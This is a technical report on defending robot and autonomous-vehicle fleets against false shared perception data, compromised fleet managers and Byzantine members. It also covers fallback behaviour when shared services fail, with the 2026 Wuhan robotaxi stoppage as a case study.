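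Frames are not independent, because the same objects, reflections and map errors remain in view. Yu and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.8 between honest frames, which reflects this. Suppose 3% of frames still raise a false alarm, but each false alarm has an 80% chance of recurring in the next frame. False alarms then come in runs of five frames on average, a new run starts in 0.6% of frames, and 64% of runs last at least three frames. Under the rule of three, each vehicle would raise about 138 false alarms an hour instead of one. The 80% is an assumption, but even a much lower value would make the rule far less effective than the simple calculation suggests.

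The calculation also depends on whether the 3% refers to frames or individual objects. Zhang and colleagues calculated CAD's rates over whole lidar images but do not specify which they counted. If the rate applied to each of 20 objects in a frame, there would be 360 false alarms a minute instead of 18. However, more than 80% of CAD's false alarms concerned places about 60 metres or more from any honest vehicle, which a slow robot could ignore.

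PoseGuard's 5% is instead the share of selected attack-free test cases that raised an alarm. Each case was built around one nearby object, so converting the figure into alarms per hour requires knowing how many such objects a vehicle meets in that time. In operation, PoseGuard would also skip most objects before the final comparison. An integrator should therefore run any of these defences on site for several weeks, without letting it affect the vehicles, and count the alarms per vehicle per hour. Most will be false, though some may reveal a tilted camera.

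### Letting remote data only add caution

Another defence works even when the robot cannot recognize false data. The robot calculates one safe speed from its own sensors and another from the shared data, and drives at the lower of the two. Shared data can then slow or stop the robot, but never make it drive faster than its own sensors allow. If the fleet shares feature maps, the robot must also run its detector on its own data alone, because nobody can separate the sources once they are fused.

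This rule blocks a false "clear" when the robot's own sensors can detect the obstacle. The attack that made a stopped car appear outside the victim's lane targets cars that the victim's own sensors can detect, so the rule would probably have prevented the late braking in those simulations.

At a blind corner, the rule works only if the speed based on the robot's own sensors is low enough. If the forklift in the earlier example keeps going at 2 metres per second when the camera's report is missing, the rule does not help. To stop within 1.5 metres without the camera, the forklift must never take that corner faster than about 1.4 metres per second. Over a ten-metre approach, this limit adds about two seconds to every trip. It also prevents the forklift from going faster when the camera reports an empty corner, which is how the simulated forklifts at Fraunhofer IKS saved time.

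The rule does not protect against an invented obstacle, because it treats braking as caution. It would have allowed all the needless braking in the same simulations. Needless braking usually delays a forklift, but a car that brakes hard for nothing on a fast road may be hit from behind. An attacker who keeps inventing people at one crossing could also bring a warehouse to a standstill.

The robot could ignore warnings that its own sensors do not confirm, but that would defeat the purpose of sharing. The ceiling camera is useful because the forklift cannot see the worker. Requiring confirmation from a second participant causes the same problem wherever only one camera has a view. Zhang and colleagues consider discarding remote data whenever a vehicle's own sensors are sufficient, but note that nobody has yet found a reliable way to do this without missing objects hidden from the vehicle.

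A graded response is a better compromise for slow robots. An unconfirmed warning makes the forklift slow to 1 metre per second, so that its scanner can still stop it in time. It stops completely only if the scanner detects something or a second source confirms the warning. A false warning then delays the forklift by about 2.5 seconds over five metres, while a true one still protects the worker. If one crossing produces many unconfirmed warnings, staff should inspect the camera. This approach is less practical for cars on fast roads, so they need confirmation from a second source early enough to brake gently.

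### Which defence suits which fleet

Researchers tested these defences on road vehicles, mostly in simulation, so the table's choices for other fleets are engineering judgements. The integrator should check them with the tests from the previous section. Every fleet in the table also needs signed messages.

| Fleet | Suitable defence | What it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse or hospital robots with fixed cameras | Remote data only add caution, with a graded response; comparison of overlapping cameras | Low speed at blind corners, ideally two views of each | Needless slowing; many false alarms about people |
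| Cars that share object lists | CAD, with trust scores for persistent errors | An honest vehicle with a view of the spot; about 0.8 Mbit/s per car | Small shifts; a trusted participant that lies once |
| Cars that share feature maps | GLST, with PoseGuard for nearby objects | Correct data from the car's own sensors | Weak attacks that avoid amplification |
| Cars whose own sensors may also be compromised | PRBI | A correct first frame and at least one honest participant | A single missing object; slow results in large groups |
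| Mining trucks and farm machines | Remote data only add caution; trust scores for known machines | Own sensors that can stop the machine in time | Often no second machine close enough to compare |
| Drones with little radio capacity | Comparison of reported positions with onboard sensors | A sensor that detects neighbouring drones | No check at all on drones without such a sensor |

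## Protecting fleet control and group decisions

A robot with reliable perception can still receive a bad order. In the warehouse, all 100 vehicles take their orders from one fleet manager, so a fault or an intruder there can affect them all. Robots that coordinate without a manager avoid this dependence, but they must reach decisions together even when some send false information.

### How orders reach a robot

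The German car industry association VDA and the engineering association VDMA develop VDA 5050, the common interface between fleet managers and robots from different makers. The current specification is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (2023) describes one fleet manager controlling all the vehicles in a plant, up to a few thousand. Messages pass through a broker, a server that forwards each message to the robots or programs that subscribe to its topic. The messaging protocol, MQTT, is also common in household devices.

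An order describes a route as a series of points and the connections between them. The manager releases only the first part, called the base, and can still change the rest, called the horizon. The robot drives to the last released point and stops there unless the manager has extended the base.

The manager cannot change a base after sending it, because the change might get lost on the wireless network. It can cancel the whole order, but the specification treats cancellation as unreliable for the same reason. A robot that loses its connection keeps its order and drives to the end of the base. At 2 metres per second, a forklift with 40 metres released keeps moving for about 20 seconds after it loses contact. With only 10 metres released, it stops after about six seconds, but then each extension has to arrive within four seconds or the forklift brakes unnecessarily. The integrator has to choose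 a length between these extremes.

In return, the robot sends a state report with its position, remaining route, load and errors whenever something relevant changes, and at least every 30 seconds. The robot itself determines when it has passed a point on its route. If it wrongly reports that it has left a crossing, the manager may send another robot in, so the manager should check such reports against the ceiling cameras where it can.

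The manager can also send instant actions, which a robot carries out immediately. They include pausing, resuming, switching to another map and overwriting the robot's estimate of its own position.

### What version 3.0 changed

Some robots follow fixed routes, while others plan their own paths between the points in an order. According to VDA (2026), version 3.0, from March 2026, is the first to cover key characteristics of these freely navigating robots. It mainly adds zones and path sharing.

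A zone is an area of the map with its own rule. The manager can block a zone, limit the speed in it, make it one-way, or require each robot to ask before entering. A robot that gets no answer in time must stay out. If permission expires or is withdrawn while the robot is inside, a zone setting determines whether the robot stops, continues or leaves. If two speed limits overlap, the lower one applies.

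With path sharing, each freely navigating robot sends the manager its planned path and, for the nearest stretch, its estimated arrival time at each point. The Robot Report's *VDMA* (2026) explains that the manager can therefore still influence traffic while the robots plan their routes in detail.

Some robots can't process zones. If only the 60 vehicles from one maker support them, blocking an aisle with a zone has no effect on the other 40, so the manager has to leave that aisle out of the orders it sends them. Each robot sends the manager a factsheet listing the zones it supports, and the integrator should check these factsheets before relying on any zone.

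VDA 5050 explicitly excludes safety requirements and must not serve as a safety standard. It also omits methods for routing robots and resolving traffic jams, the division of responsibilities between the companies involved, and cybersecurity. A robot that follows the specification perfectly may therefore still fail to stop for a person, and two products that follow it may cause gridlock together.

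### What a faulty manager can cause

If the fleet manager cannot change the settings of a vehicle's safety scanner or override its stop signal, a wrong order cannot make the vehicle keep driving towards a person the scanner has detected. But a faulty or compromised manager can still do considerable damage.

| What the manager gets wrong | What the vehicles do | What the scanner leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
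| Sends two vehicles into one aisle from opposite ends | Stop in front of each other | The aisle stays blocked |
| Releases routes that depend on each other | Wait for each other indefinitely | A deadlock, although no vehicle has a fault |
| Sends no orders, or the wrong ones | Stand idle or deliver to the wrong place | Missed deliveries |
| Blocks a zone that covers the whole hall | All that support zones stop where they are | Vehicles may stand in front of emergency exits |
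| Removes a speed limit at a blind corner | Arrive too fast | The scanner may detect a person too late |
| Gives the wrong height for setting down a load | Lower the load in the wrong place | A scanner near the floor does not protect against falling loads |

Four vehicles are enough to cause a deadlock. Suppose they drive around a block of racks in the same direction, each occupying one side and waiting for the vehicle ahead to clear the next side. None of them can move until one reverses or gets another route. The manager is responsible for resolving deadlocks, so if it caused this one, a person may have to resolve it.

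The problems in the speed limit and load rows are the most serious because they can lead directly to an injury. At the blind corner described earlier, a forklift that arrived too fast hit the worker even though its scanner worked. If only the manager's zone slows the forklift there, the manager is performing a safety function. The integrator should therefore store the corner's speed limit in the forklift's safety controller, where the manager cannot raise it, and have the forklift recognize the corner without relying on the manager.

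VDA's specification allows a setup where the fleet manager's resume command also restarts a robot that someone has paused with a button on the vehicle. A technician should therefore use the emergency stop before reaching into the lifting gear, and the integrator should check that the fleet manager cannot release that stop.

All of this assumes that the vehicle has its own collision protection and that the manager sends only routes and tasks. Some designs give the central computer more control. *Secure Integration of 5G in Industrial Networks* (2024) describes a research system in which factory servers improved the vehicles' routes and obstacle avoidance using their sensor data, which cut travel times by 32% on average. The servers could also send commands directly to the vehicles' motors. An assessor of such a system has to show that the onboard protection can still override these commands.

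### Weaknesses found in hospital carts and walking robots

In April 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned hospitals about the server that controls Aethon's TUG delivery carts. Its advisory, *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, lists five flaws in all versions before version 24. An attacker could create administrator accounts or take control of the robots without logging in. The agency rated the most serious 9.8 out of 10. The Hacker News' *JekyllBot:5 Flaws Let Attackers Take Control of Aethon TUG Hospital Robots* reports that attackers could have interfered with the delivery of medication and laboratory samples.

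The flaws were in the server, so even a hospital with secure carts would have been exposed. Aethon fixed them there by updating the servers, and it also checked that firewalls were active at every site. At the time of the advisory, CISA knew of no public attack method for these flaws. The advisory mentions "full control of robot functions" but does not specify whether this included the carts' own obstacle detection. An assessor would need to find out, because an attacker who controlled obstacle detection could injure people as well as delay deliveries.

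In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness that could let an attack spread without a server. It affected two four-legged and two humanoid models from the Chinese maker Unitree, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The robots use Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, when an owner first connects them to Wi-Fi. A flaw in this set-up function let someone nearby take full control of a robot. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that all units shared the same built-in keys, so a method that worked on one robot worked on the others.

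The researchers concluded that a compromised robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and take them over automatically. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, and *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) also describes the spread as possible but not observed. If each compromised robot took over one more every minute, a fleet of 100 within range of each other would be fully compromised in seven minutes. The official severity score, 7.3 out of 10 according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, does not account for how many robots share the flaw.

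Unitree stated on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports two more flaws that allow a complete takeover of one humanoid model, one of which starts over Bluetooth, and notes that nobody had verified which software versions fix them. An operator should therefore ask exactly which version contains a fix and confirm that every robot runs it.

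### Protecting the fleet manager

The first protection is authentication. *Towards Secure Wireless Mesh Networks for UAV Swarm Connectivity* (2021) points out that MQTT does not require authentication or encrypt messages by default. VDA leaves both to the broker's configuration. The integrator should set the broker to accept only vehicles with a valid certificate.

A valid login should not, however, give access to every robot. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a developer who wanted to steer his own DJI robot vacuum found that his login also reached about 7,000 others in more than 20 countries. The encryption was intact, but the MQTT broker checked only that he was a legitimate user, not which vacuums he was entitled to access.

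The remedy is to give each account only the rights it needs, a principle called least privilege. VDA 5050 makes this fairly easy because its suggested topic names contain the robot's maker and serial number. The broker's rules for the warehouse could look like this.

| Account | May send | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Its own state reports, path and factsheet | Orders, instant actions, zones and replies addressed to it |
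| Fleet manager | Orders, instant actions, zones and replies | State reports and factsheets from all vehicles |
| Display in the control room | Nothing | Positions and errors |

With these rules, someone who takes over one vehicle can send false reports about that vehicle but cannot give orders to the other 99. The rules do not protect against an intruder who controls the broker or the manager. According to VDA's specification, a robot cannot verify who sent an instant action, and the standard message header has no field for a signature. An integrator who wants vehicles to check that an order came from the manager has to agree with every vehicle maker on an addition to the standard.

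Network separation reduces the number of people and computers that can reach the manager. CISA recommends keeping control systems off the internet, placing them behind firewalls and isolating them from the office network. A firewall around the whole company is not enough, as a flaw in the software of Universal Robots' industrial arms shows. According to TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'*, the firewall usually keeps attackers on the internet away from the arms, but an infected computer on the same factory network could reach them. The separation must also cover every radio link. A firewall would not have stopped an attack passing between Unitree robots by Bluetooth, so Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to switch off Bluetooth as well as isolate the Wi-Fi network.

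Even an authorized manager can send a harmful order, for instance when a technician loads the wrong map. The integrator can limit how many vehicles one order affects. VDA 5050 separates downloading a map from enabling it, so every vehicle can store the new map in advance and the manager can then enable it on a few at a time. If the limit is five vehicles a minute, a change takes 20 minutes to reach a fleet of 100, and staff can stop it before then.

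A gradual change also makes some shared errors visible. If only five vehicles use a map that is off by half a metre, they pass the racks at a different distance than the other 95 do, and the scanners can measure the difference. The manager should keep these five in a separate part of the hall during the trial, because two vehicles with different maps may misjudge the distance between them.

A component other than the manager has to enforce such limits, because an intruder who controls the manager could remove them. The broker can count map changes and hold back any above the limit, and each vehicle can reject commands for speeds or areas that its own settings forbid. Stopping should not require a second person's approval, because someone could be injured during the wait. Resuming the whole fleet, changing zones and installing updates can wait for that approval. These limits are based on engineering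 judgement, and neither VDA 5050 nor the advisories prescribe them.

### Agreement when some members lie

Robots can also coordinate directly. *Integration of 5G and Industrial Digital Models* (2026) gives the example of a steel pressing plant where two driverless vehicles regularly send each other their positions to avoid colliding. If one vehicle receives nothing from the other for a set time, it stops, and it continues only after messages have arrived at the normal rate for a while. This rule protects against a lost connection but not against a false position, and there is no third vehicle whose data could reveal the error.

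A member with a Byzantine fault may send any message, including different ones to different receivers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by the computer scientists Lamport, Shostak and Pease. They proved that if members exchange unsigned messages, a group of n members can be sure of reaching agreement with f faulty ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

A group therefore needs at least four members to tolerate one faulty member. To see why three are too few, suppose robot A orders robots B and C either to cross an aisle or to wait. B and C then tell each other which order they received.

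If A is faulty, it may order B to cross and C to wait. B then has an order from A to cross and a report from C that A ordered C to wait. B would receive the same two messages if A were working correctly and had ordered both to cross, but C was faulty and misreported its order. In that case B should obey A. Since B can't distinguish the two cases, it must cross in both. By the same reasoning, C must obey its order to wait, so when A is faulty, the two working robots do different things.

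With a fourth robot, D, the robots can decide by majority vote. If A tells B and C to cross but tells D to wait, then B, C and D tell each other what they heard, and each ends up with two votes for crossing and one for waiting. If A is honest and D lies, B and C each still have two correct votes out of three. This takes nine messages. With seven robots, two of which may be faulty, the original method needs 156 messages, though later methods need far fewer.

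Signatures help because C could forward A's signed order to B. Two contradictory orders with A's signature would prove A is faulty. Honest members can then agree even if most of the group is faulty, as long as every message arrives within a known time. A wireless network may not guarantee this, and without a time limit the group again needs at least 3f + 1 members, even with signatures.

By this formula, a fleet of 100 tolerates 33 faulty vehicles. A bad update that affects every vehicle from one maker would exceed that limit in the warehouse, which has 60 vehicles from one company and 40 from the other. To tolerate the failure of any one maker's vehicles, the operator would have to buy from at least four companies, with each supplying less than a third of the fleet. Few operators would buy from that many companies just to satisfy a voting rule.

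### Averaging without the extremes

Robots often need to agree on a number, such as the distance to a meeting point, rather than on a yes or no. They can do this by repeatedly averaging their values with their neighbours' values, but a single robot that keeps reporting the same false value can pull the whole group towards that value.

The W-MSR rule (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced) limits this influence. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues analysed it in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013). Each robot sorts the values it receives from its neighbours, at most F of which are assumed to be faulty. It discards the F highest of the values above its own and the F lowest of those below. If fewer than F values lie on one side, it discards all of them. It then averages the rest with its own value and repeats the process.

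Suppose F is 2 and a robot that measures 5.0 metres hears 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 9 and 9. Four values are higher than its own, so it discards the two highest, both 9. Only 4.9 is lower, so it discards that too. It averages the others with its own value:

(5.0 + 5.0 + 5.1 + 5.2) / 4 = 5.075 metres

A plain average of all seven values would have been about 6.17 metres. The rule does not identify which neighbours sent false values, and it also discards a genuine value of 4.9. If a third neighbour also reported 9, one false value would be kept and the result would be 5.86 metres.

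When the assumptions hold, the honest robots' values always stay within the range they started with, but a lying robot can still influence where in that range the group settles. Here the effect is small because the honest measurements lie between 4.9 and 5.2 metres. If honest sensors differed by two metres, a lying robot could influence the result within a two-metre range.

The honest robots also need enough links to reach a common value. For example, two halls might each hold a few robots, with no robot hearing more than two robots in the other hall. If the robots in one hall start at 5 metres and those in the other at 7, every robot discards the values from the other hall as possible lies, so the halls never agree even though every robot is honest.

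The network condition rules this out. For any two separate groups of robots, it requires at least one group to contain a robot that receives values from at least 2F + 1 robots outside that group. With F = 2, that is five robots, of which at most two can be faulty, so at least three are working correctly. Even after the robot discards two values on each side, at least one value from outside its group still affects its average.

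Nine robots that all hear each other meet this condition for F = 2, but eight do not, because if they are split into two groups of four, each robot hears only four robots outside its own group. When every robot hears every other, the condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since 3F + 1 = 7 robots are enough. In a warehouse, racks block radio signals and the links change as vehicles move, so an integrator would have to check the condition along typical routes as well as on a network diagram.

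### Experiments with physical swarms

In *Robot Swarms Neutralize Harmful Byzantine Robots Using a Blockchain-Based Token Economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tested another approach with up to 24 small physical robots. The robots had to work together to estimate how much of a floor was white. They shared a blockchain, a record that each robot stores and that no single robot can rewrite. A program on the blockchain managed a supply of digital tokens.

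A robot had to spend tokens to contribute an estimate, and it got tokens back only if its estimate was close enough to the others'. Robots that kept sending false estimates soon ran out of tokens and could no longer influence the result. The researchers also simulated more than 100 robots to study the method in larger groups and over longer periods.

The experiments showed that small robots can maintain such a record themselves while moving. But their task was to estimate the colour of a floor, where a value that is wrong for a minute harms nobody. Adding entries to a blockchain also usually takes seconds, so a forklift could use the method to decide whether to keep an aisle closed on the shared map, but not to decide when to brake.

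Any vote also requires the group to know how many members it has, because otherwise one attacker who poses as ten robots gets ten votes. In *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (2017), Gil, Kumar and colleagues used a flying robot that analyzed the physical properties of Wi-Fi signals to recognize when several supposed robots were really one transmitter. A warehouse that already gives each vehicle a certificate can count one vote per certificate instead.

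### When all the voters are wrong together

The Byzantine bound and the W-MSR rule are both based on the number of faulty members. They offer no protection when honest robots make the same mistake because of a shared map, perception model or position source.

Suppose the robots in the averaging example load a map that makes every distance half a metre too long. The robot that should measure 5.0 metres measures 5.5, and four neighbours report 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and 5.7. The other two neighbours take their position from a surveyed mark on the floor and correctly report 5.0. The robot discards the two lowest values, which are the correct ones, and the two highest, 5.6 and 5.7. Its new value is (5.4 + 5.5 + 5.5) / 3, or about 5.47 metres. In a token system like Strobel's, the two correct robots could lose their tokens for disagreeing with the majority.

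Voting loses most of its benefit if even a small fraction of the robots' errors are shared. Suppose seven robots vote on whether an aisle is free, and each is wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in three million votes. But if a tenth of each robot's errors come from a source that misleads all seven, the majority is wrong at least once in a thousand votes. Adding more robots of the same kind does not bring the error rate below that.

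Voting therefore works better when each independent source gets a vote than when each robot does. If seven vehicles use the same map, their agreement about a position is only one piece of evidence. Each reference that doesn't depend on the map can add another. The inventory of shared dependencies shows which sources are independent. When an independent source contradicts a large majority, the manager should slow the vehicles concerned and alert staff instead of discarding the conflicting value.

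Votes are most useful for decisions that are reversible and not urgent, such as which vehicle takes a job or whether a map entry is out of date. Like other remote data, a vote may make a forklift more cautious, but it should not be able to cancel a stop that the forklift's own scanner has triggered.

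## Deciding what robots do when shared services fail

A robot receives votes, orders and shared positions only while the network works, so the designer has to decide in advance what each robot does when they stop arriving. This reaction, called a fallback, has to suit the robot's location. It also has to suit the whole fleet, because one failure can trigger it in every robot at once.

### Six ways to react

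A robot that loses a shared service can react in any of six ways, or try several in turn. The table is based on engineering judgement and assumes that the robot's own brakes, steering and sensors still work.

| Reaction | What the robot needs on board | Where it suits | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on its own sensors | A stored map and a way to estimate its position | Robotaxis, which normally drive on their own software | At blind corners where shared data set the speed |
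| Slow down | Sensors that see further than the stopping distance | Forklifts near a crossing | On fast roads, where others may hit it from behind |
| Finish the current movement | The last order and a position good enough to complete it | Vehicles inside a crossing | If another robot has an order for the same space |
| Leave the traffic lane | Sensors to the side and rear, a map of stopping places | Cars on a road with a shoulder | If there is no free space |
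| Stop in place | Brakes | Slow vehicles in an empty aisle | In fast traffic or on an escape route |
| Wait for help | Battery power and a working link | Vehicles already clear of traffic | If hundreds wait at once, or the link is what failed |

A robot that estimates its position from its wheels can continue for only a limited distance. If the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled and the aisle leaves 30 centimetres on each side of the robot, it may touch a rack after 30 metres, so it should stop well before that.

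Stopping in place needs the least equipment and is usually safe for one warehouse vehicle, but many vehicles stopping at once can block an escape route. Suppose a hall has 200 aisle sections, each just wide enough for one vehicle, and an escape route runs through ten of them. One vehicle that stops in a random section has a 5% chance of blocking the route. If 100 vehicles stop at random in different sections, the chance that at least one blocks it is 99.9%.

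A vehicle that loses its connection can avoid blocking a crossing or escape route by finishing its current movement. Under VDA 5050, vehicles complete the stretch of route already released to them even without a connection, so the manager can end every stretch at a place where a vehicle is allowed to stop. But a faulty manager could release the wrong stretch, so each vehicle should also store a map of the places where it must not stop.

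A drone cannot just stop, because hovering uses up its battery. It can land where it is, unless there are people or water below. It can also return to its launch point, but at Docklands that would probably have caused many collisions. Landing in groups reduces that risk but takes time. If 500 drones land ten at a time and each group needs 20 seconds, the last group lands after almost 17 minutes, so every drone needs that much battery power in reserve.

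### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped in traffic across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* reports that more than 100 cars stopped and that police gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause. Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts the Wuhan fleet at about 400 cars, so roughly a quarter of the fleet stopped. That share is weak evidence about the cause unless we also know how many cars were on the road.

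Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road without traffic lights. The doors opened, but several passengers did not dare step out into moving traffic. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, mentions local accounts of people who stayed inside for nearly two hours.

One of them, a Mr Lu, told Chinese media that his car had stopped between fast-moving lorries and that the SOS button did not connect him to anyone. At about 10 pm, after almost two hours, the car drove itself to the shoulder. He still did not know where he could safely walk, and left only when police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at about 11 pm.

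Other passengers had different experiences with the emergency line. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger whose car screen promised staff within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, but the passenger got through on the SOS button in seconds and left the car. ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service. As in San Francisco, many people needed the same help line at once.

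Police reported no injuries. However, according to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published a hundred days later, several vehicles rear-ended others because drivers could not avoid the stationary cars in time.

For example, a driver at 80 km/h covers 33 metres in a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, then needs another 41 metres to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared. If a lorry ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary car 40 metres away, the driver hits it at about 73 km/h unless there is room to swerve.

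The danger also grows with the length of the stop and the number of cars stopped. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 vehicles an hour approach in the blocked lane and one driver in 100,000 fails to react. A car stopped there for two hours has about a 2% chance of being hit. With 100 such cars, we would expect about two collisions, so a stop that looks acceptable for one car may not be acceptable for a fleet.

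Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. Sing Tao Headline, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese government also stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles. In early August, passengers could again order cars in three districts: the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang. FintecDaily describes these as outlying areas with simpler traffic. Some users in Caidian placed orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

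### Competing explanations

According to the commentary in ifeng, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a programmed stop in place. Customer service also told several passengers that the network was at fault. But the commentary cites no source for its explanation, and call centre staff may have known no more than the passengers did.

A different account appeared at the end of April. According to NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, which cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters, a preliminary investigation found that Baidu engineers had, without authorization, ordered moving cars to stop in place to collect data. This account remains unconfirmed. Investigators planned to finish their report by the end of May, and the city's transport bureau had promised on 2 April to publish its findings. But in early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed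 the exact cause or its repairs.

If the cars stopped because they lost contact, Baidu has to change how they behave without a connection, but if engineers ordered the stop, it has to limit who can stop many cars at once. The earlier advice that anyone should be able to stop a fleet without a second person's approval suits a warehouse, but a mass stop on an elevated road is dangerous. There, the ordinary stop command should make each car leave the lane before stopping. An immediate stop should be a separate command for a car that is about to hit something.

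Either way, at least some of the cars could probably have done better than stop in the lane. Mr Lu's car eventually drove itself to the shoulder, so it could still steer, brake and find a place to stop, though it may have needed a restored connection or a new command to begin.

### Whether a pause in traffic counts as safe

When an automated car cannot continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that keeps the risk of a crash low. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. A level 3 car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over, while a level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without one.

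In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to this definition. He argues that pausing in an active traffic lane while waiting for remote assistance, in a way that a human driver would not, should not count as a minimal risk condition, and that a system that depends on such pauses is arguably level 3. If any stationary car met the definition, a company could call its system level 4 even though the car needs a person to get it out of danger.

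Operators have a reasonable argument for stopping when a car is uncertain. A wrong guess at a junction can injure someone within a second, whereas a short wait usually causes only a delay. Waymo describes its requests for confirmation as a way to make the safest choice, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). An industry insider quoted by HK01 suggested that the cars in Wuhan had detected something unexpected and stopped as a safety strategy. The insider said that Waymo's cars had stopped in San Francisco for the same reason and that local rules required it. That doesn't match Waymo's account, in which the cars were waiting for answers from remote staff.

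The best response depends largely on what has failed. If a car loses its front sensors or its steering, changing lanes may be more dangerous than staying in its lane, so stopping immediately can be the best option left. If it loses only its connection, it can still sense the traffic around it as well as before. There is then little reason for it to stop in a fast lane if it can reach a shoulder, unless remote staff were handling part of the driving that the car cannot take over.

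In its best practice for remote assistance, the industry group AVSC (2023) expects a car that exceeds its design limits to reach a minimal risk condition, and also allows it to request remote assistance. *Automated road transport systems* (2024), from the French transport ministry's DGITM, includes remote intervention among the functions that contribute to safe operation. An operator who relies on remote intervention for safety also has to show what happens when nobody responds.

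### China's mandatory standard

China's first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems is GB 44721-2026. The authorities issued it on 30 July 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler used language models to prepare it and says it is not authoritative. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024. TechNode confirms both points and reports that the final text is public and covers remote assistance.

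In *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, the Xinhua reporter Tang (2026) interviewed Sun Hang, one of the drafters of China's new national standard. Sun said that a level 3 car should move to the roadside, where it does not obstruct traffic, before it stops. A level 4 car should reach a safe area that does not obstruct traffic, which he called a higher requirement, and must do so without relying on a driver inside.

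Stopping in the middle lane of a ring road conflicts with these aims, but they are not simply a response to Wuhan. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that the ministry's draft from February, seven weeks before the stoppage, already described moving a level 3 car out of the way when its driver fails to respond. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that one of Baidu's Apollo companies also helped to draft the standard.

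The requirement most relevant to a lost connection is less well documented. ifeng reports that the version submitted for approval in June requires a car to choose and carry out a reasonable response with its own systems, rather than leave the problem to remote staff, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Sun does not mention this rule in the interview, so an assessor should check its wording in the final text before relying on it.

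Even a car that meets these requirements may not find room if the cars around it need the same space. A shoulder 300 metres long holds about 40 cars at seven metres each. If 60 cars head for it, about 20 must go elsewhere, and without a connection they cannot find out from the fleet manager which places are free. An operator can give each car several stopping places in advance and vary their order between cars.

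Local rules can also require quick help. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has required operators to send staff within 15 minutes to a driverless test vehicle that cannot move. That is practical for one car, but if 100 cars stopped at once, ten crews that each took 20 minutes per car, including travel, would need three hours and 20 minutes to clear them.

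### Waiting until the battery runs out

On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco after the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, blames heavy traffic, large crowds and unexpected road closures. Some cars sat so long that their batteries ran out. Waymo's roadside crew cleared some, and tow trucks removed others. Some people reported being stuck for hours, but nobody reported an injury.

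Clark does not mention a failure of the network or of remote assistance. The cars shared only the blocked streets, which nearby human drivers shared too. The incident is still relevant to fallback because a robotaxi can wait only as long as its battery lasts. While stationary, it still has to power its computers, sensors and air conditioning. If these use 3 kilowatts, a car with 15 kilowatt-hours left runs out after five hours. Someone then has to tow it, even if the road clears.

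If it can, a car should leave a congested area while it still has enough power to reach a stopping place. Otherwise, it should switch off what it does not need and report how many minutes of power remain. The operator can then send crews first to the cars that will soon become obstacles.

### Emergency exercises

Smith and Matthew Wansley, a law professor at the Cardozo School of Law, argue that officials should require robotaxi companies to take part in simulations of different emergencies. Their paper is dated October 2025, two months before the San Francisco blackout. Smart Cities Dive quotes their reasoning that officials should not wait for a real emergency to find out whether companies can meet their obligations.

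Smith says such planning should cover problems such as lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by the automated cars themselves. It should also consider people who depend on these cars, for instance in an evacuation. He wants developers and regulators to plan with local officials, who often know their streets best but have the least power over the companies. A federal advisory committee, since disbanded, similarly recommended scenario planning in late 2024.

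Smith also raises the possibility that remote assistants are available but a car's software rejects everything they suggest. An ordinary staffing calculation does not cover this case, so an exercise should include a car that will not accept advice as well as a control room that cannot answer.

These exercises would be less useful if the company chose the emergency and prepared for it, so city officials could choose the time and the failed service, announce them only at the start, and have dispatchers call the real hotline. A simulated map of stopped cars would be enough to test whether a fire crew learns which streets are blocked.

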